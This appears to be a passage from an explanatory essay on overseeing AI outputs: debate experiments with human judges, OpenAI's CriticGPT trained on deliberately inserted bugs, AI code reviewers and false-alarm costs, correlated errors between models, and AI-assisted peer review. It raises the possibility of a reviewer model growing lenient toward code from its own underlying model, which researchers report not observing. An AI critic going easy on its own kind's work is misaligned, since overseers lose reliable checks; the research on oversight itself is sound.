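These figures come from 21 judges, whom the researchers selected from 30 partly for the quality of their written reasoning. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater defending the right answer argued it weakly, often with badly chosen quotations.

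A verified quotation shows only that the words are in the text. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain sabotaged the engine, and one debater quotes him as saying "I never touched it." The quotation is real, but he confesses two pages later. An adviser assigned to defend the captain would leave out the confession, but in a debate, the opponent can quote it. If the text is wrong, as in the example of the loan file with the paid-off car, both debaters can quote the error and have it verified.

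The experiment also favoured debate in two ways. First, one of the two answers was always right, whereas in practice both debaters could be defending a mistake. Second, the experiment's adviser was wrong half the time, so a judge who copied it would score 50%. Nobody would use such an adviser in practice, and the experiment can't show whether debate is better than following a system that is usually right.

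### Judges who already have a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate works on people with strong opinions. They asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the single adviser, and had reference sources it could cite. The adviser again argued for a randomly assigned side.

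| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The 15.2-point improvement that the abstract reports for mainstream judges is the difference between their final scores with debate and with the adviser. About half of that difference arose because the adviser made these judges less accurate. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Among sceptics, debate's 4.7-point lead over the adviser was not statistically significant.

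In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge gave up the right answer in about half of those sessions.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, before non-expert judges. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but stayed roughly unchanged, at 48.8%, with a single adviser.

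This is a smaller success than it sounds, because the judges' accuracy began below the 50% expected from guessing. Many started with false beliefs about the topic, so a debate that merely confused them all into guessing would have raised their accuracy to 50%. Combining the votes of small groups of judges, weighted by their confidence, raised final accuracy to 65.3%, but letting people discuss the debate afterwards didn't help.

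Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) made a more realistic comparison in *Confirmation bias*. Their 192 participants answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could chat with a model that they knew was right most of the time. Half first read arguments for both answers.

People who had read both arguments finished with 73% correct, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. Copying the model's answers would have scored 75%. The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Like seeing evidence for every option, hearing both sides may help people catch errors without outperforming a good recommendation overall.

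### How OpenAI trained a critic

A critic can challenge an answer without defending an alternative. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT.

To train a critic, the researchers needed code with known mistakes. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and to describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

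Contractors then compared several critiques of the same code without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They scored every critique from 1 to 7 on these points:

- whether it caught the inserted bug
- whether it left out any clear and serious problem
- whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks
- how helpful it was overall

The researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT. It caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more than the reviewers. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where ChatGPT had made the error itself. OpenAI's announcement instead gives 63% as how often raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's,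 so one of these descriptions is presumably wrong.

Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k favours longer critiques. They didn't know which setting would be best for the people using them.

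People working with CriticGPT balanced thoroughness against invented bugs better than people or CriticGPT alone. They started from its draft critique, often deleted comments and occasionally added their own. The resulting critiques were more thorough than those people wrote unaided, and had fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than the unaided critiques.

CriticGPT also found fault with ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When new reviewers saw those answers with the critique, they agreed in 24% of cases that the critique had found a substantial problem. Without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of that gap probably reflects real problems that the critiques helped reviewers notice, but the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and plausible false criticisms could have persuaded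 some reviewers.

### A line, an input and a wrong result

Suppose a lender requires a median monthly income of at least €2,500, and a model writes this function to calculate it:

```
1  def median_income(incomes):
2      ordered = sorted(incomes)
3      return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

A critic comments: "Line 3 is wrong for an even number of months. For incomes of 1,800, 2,000, 2,600 and 3,000 it returns 2,600, but the median is 2,300."

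The programmer can run the function on those four numbers and see 2,600. She can then work out the median, which is halfway between the two middle values:

(2,000 + 2,600) / 2 = 2,300

She can now reject the code for a reason that any colleague can confirm. She also knows that the bug can overstate the income of anyone who submits an even number of months. This applicant would pass the test even though their median income is below the minimum.

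Another critic gives the same function a quality score of 3 out of 10. The programmer can't tell whether the problem is the median, the lack of comments, or how the function handles an empty list. If she tests the function with three months of income and then five, both results will be correct, and she may reasonably decide that the critic was wrong.

The detailed format also makes false criticism easier to reject. Suppose the first critic adds, "Line 2 reorders the original list, so later code will match incomes to the wrong months." In a minute, she can run the function, print the original list and find it unchanged, because `sorted` makes a copy. A vague criticism such as "this function may not be robust" could take her much longer to check, because no single test can refute it.

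### What a false alarm costs

OpenAI changed its priorities when it built a critic for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that can read a whole codebase and run programs. They accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want comments that maximise

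P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, it is worth making when

60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) > 0

which means p must be above about 21%. For a bug that would cost only ten minutes to fix later, p must be above 75%. A critic should therefore mention a doubtful security hole but keep quiet about a doubtful spelling mistake.

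The formula scores only the comments the critic makes, so it doesn't measure how many bugs the critic misses. A critic that comments less often also produces more clean reviews, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

OpenAI reports that programmers change their code after 52.7% of comments from its own AI reviewer. A change doesn't prove that the comment was right, since complying may be quicker than arguing. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which programmers left about 60–70% of AI comments unresolved, but some of those comments may have been correct.

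Programmers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) often complained that AI comments were too long or complex (53%). Almost a third said the AI could make incorrect comments because it had no access to unwritten information about the project. In that case, the programmer has evidence that the AI critic lacks.

### Looking where the critic points

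A critique can also affect where people look. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an automated review to start from. When they had an automated review, they concentrated on the places it mentioned and found more minor problems than developers working without help, but did not find a greater number of serious ones.

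A very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that sharing an AI critic can also make reviewers' ratings more alike. Four people who had read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement is weak evidence that the new ratings are more reliable, because the same critique influenced all four people.

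Reviewers could at least preserve their own concerns by writing them down before they open the critique. Programmers could also review some of the files in which the critic found no problems.

Critiques are more useful when they point to something the reviewer can check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software that checks creditors' court filings against legal requirements and cites the relevant passages. People using it made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and they worked faster. The filings were written by people, but a reviewer would check an AI-written filing the same way.

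In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant to help them fact-check AI outputs. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

### Mistakes that both models miss

A second model is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two reviewers each get 20% of cases wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they are both wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. With a correlation of φ between their errors, the share is

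0.2² + φ × 0.2 × 0.8

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured such correlations on almost 4,000 questions. The correlation was 0.60 between two models from different companies and 0.41 between people and a model. With these correlations, the two models in this example would both be wrong in 13.6% of cases, and a person and a model would both be wrong in 10.6%.

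But that advantage can shrink once people see a model's suggestions. Of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, groups of three people answered 36.7% correctly without help. When they could see three candidate answers from Sonnet, this fell to 20.6%, though their overall accuracy barely changed. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove the suggestions caused the drop.

OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model that writes the code. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it has become lenient towards its own work and so far report none, but they acknowledge that they cannot measure such leniency directly.

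Whether a second model catches a mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs planted in code, such as a wrong rule for leap years. For bugs that depended on knowledge of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100% across a panel of four models.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Using several critics therefore finds more errors, but it may also produce more false alarms, which Litvak didn't count.

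Omissions are hard for critics partly because there is no faulty sentence to quote. A person who knows what a complete paper should contain can use a checklist to look for omissions.

### When no quotation settles the matter

Khan and colleagues expect debate to work only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without such evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was true. Even when quotations are genuine, some disagreements are about what the evidence means or which standard to apply.

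Reviewing a scientific paper involves both checking facts and making judgments. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a scientist credited an AI with noticing that a paper listed numbers in the wrong order and so reported a physiologically impossible value. Anyone can confirm this error from the paper, but deciding whether the research is original enough to publish takes judgment. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that people wrote 80% of the comments about novelty and the paper as a whole, while AI reviewers concentrated on technical and surface faults.

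People who used AI reviews at a large AI conference reported a similar division of labour. In the survey for *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 46.6% of the conference's reviewers and organisers agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI had changed their view of the paper under review.

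Running the code can't always settle whether even the median function is correct. Suppose the lender's policy is to use "the middle month's income", and the programmer has four months. One model argues that this means the usual median, €2,300. Another argues that it means an actual month's income, and that €2,600 is the fairer choice because the applicant's pay has been rising. Both can quote the policy accurately. The programmer has learned that the policy is ambiguous, but she needs whoever sets it to decide what it means before she can say that line 3 is wrong.
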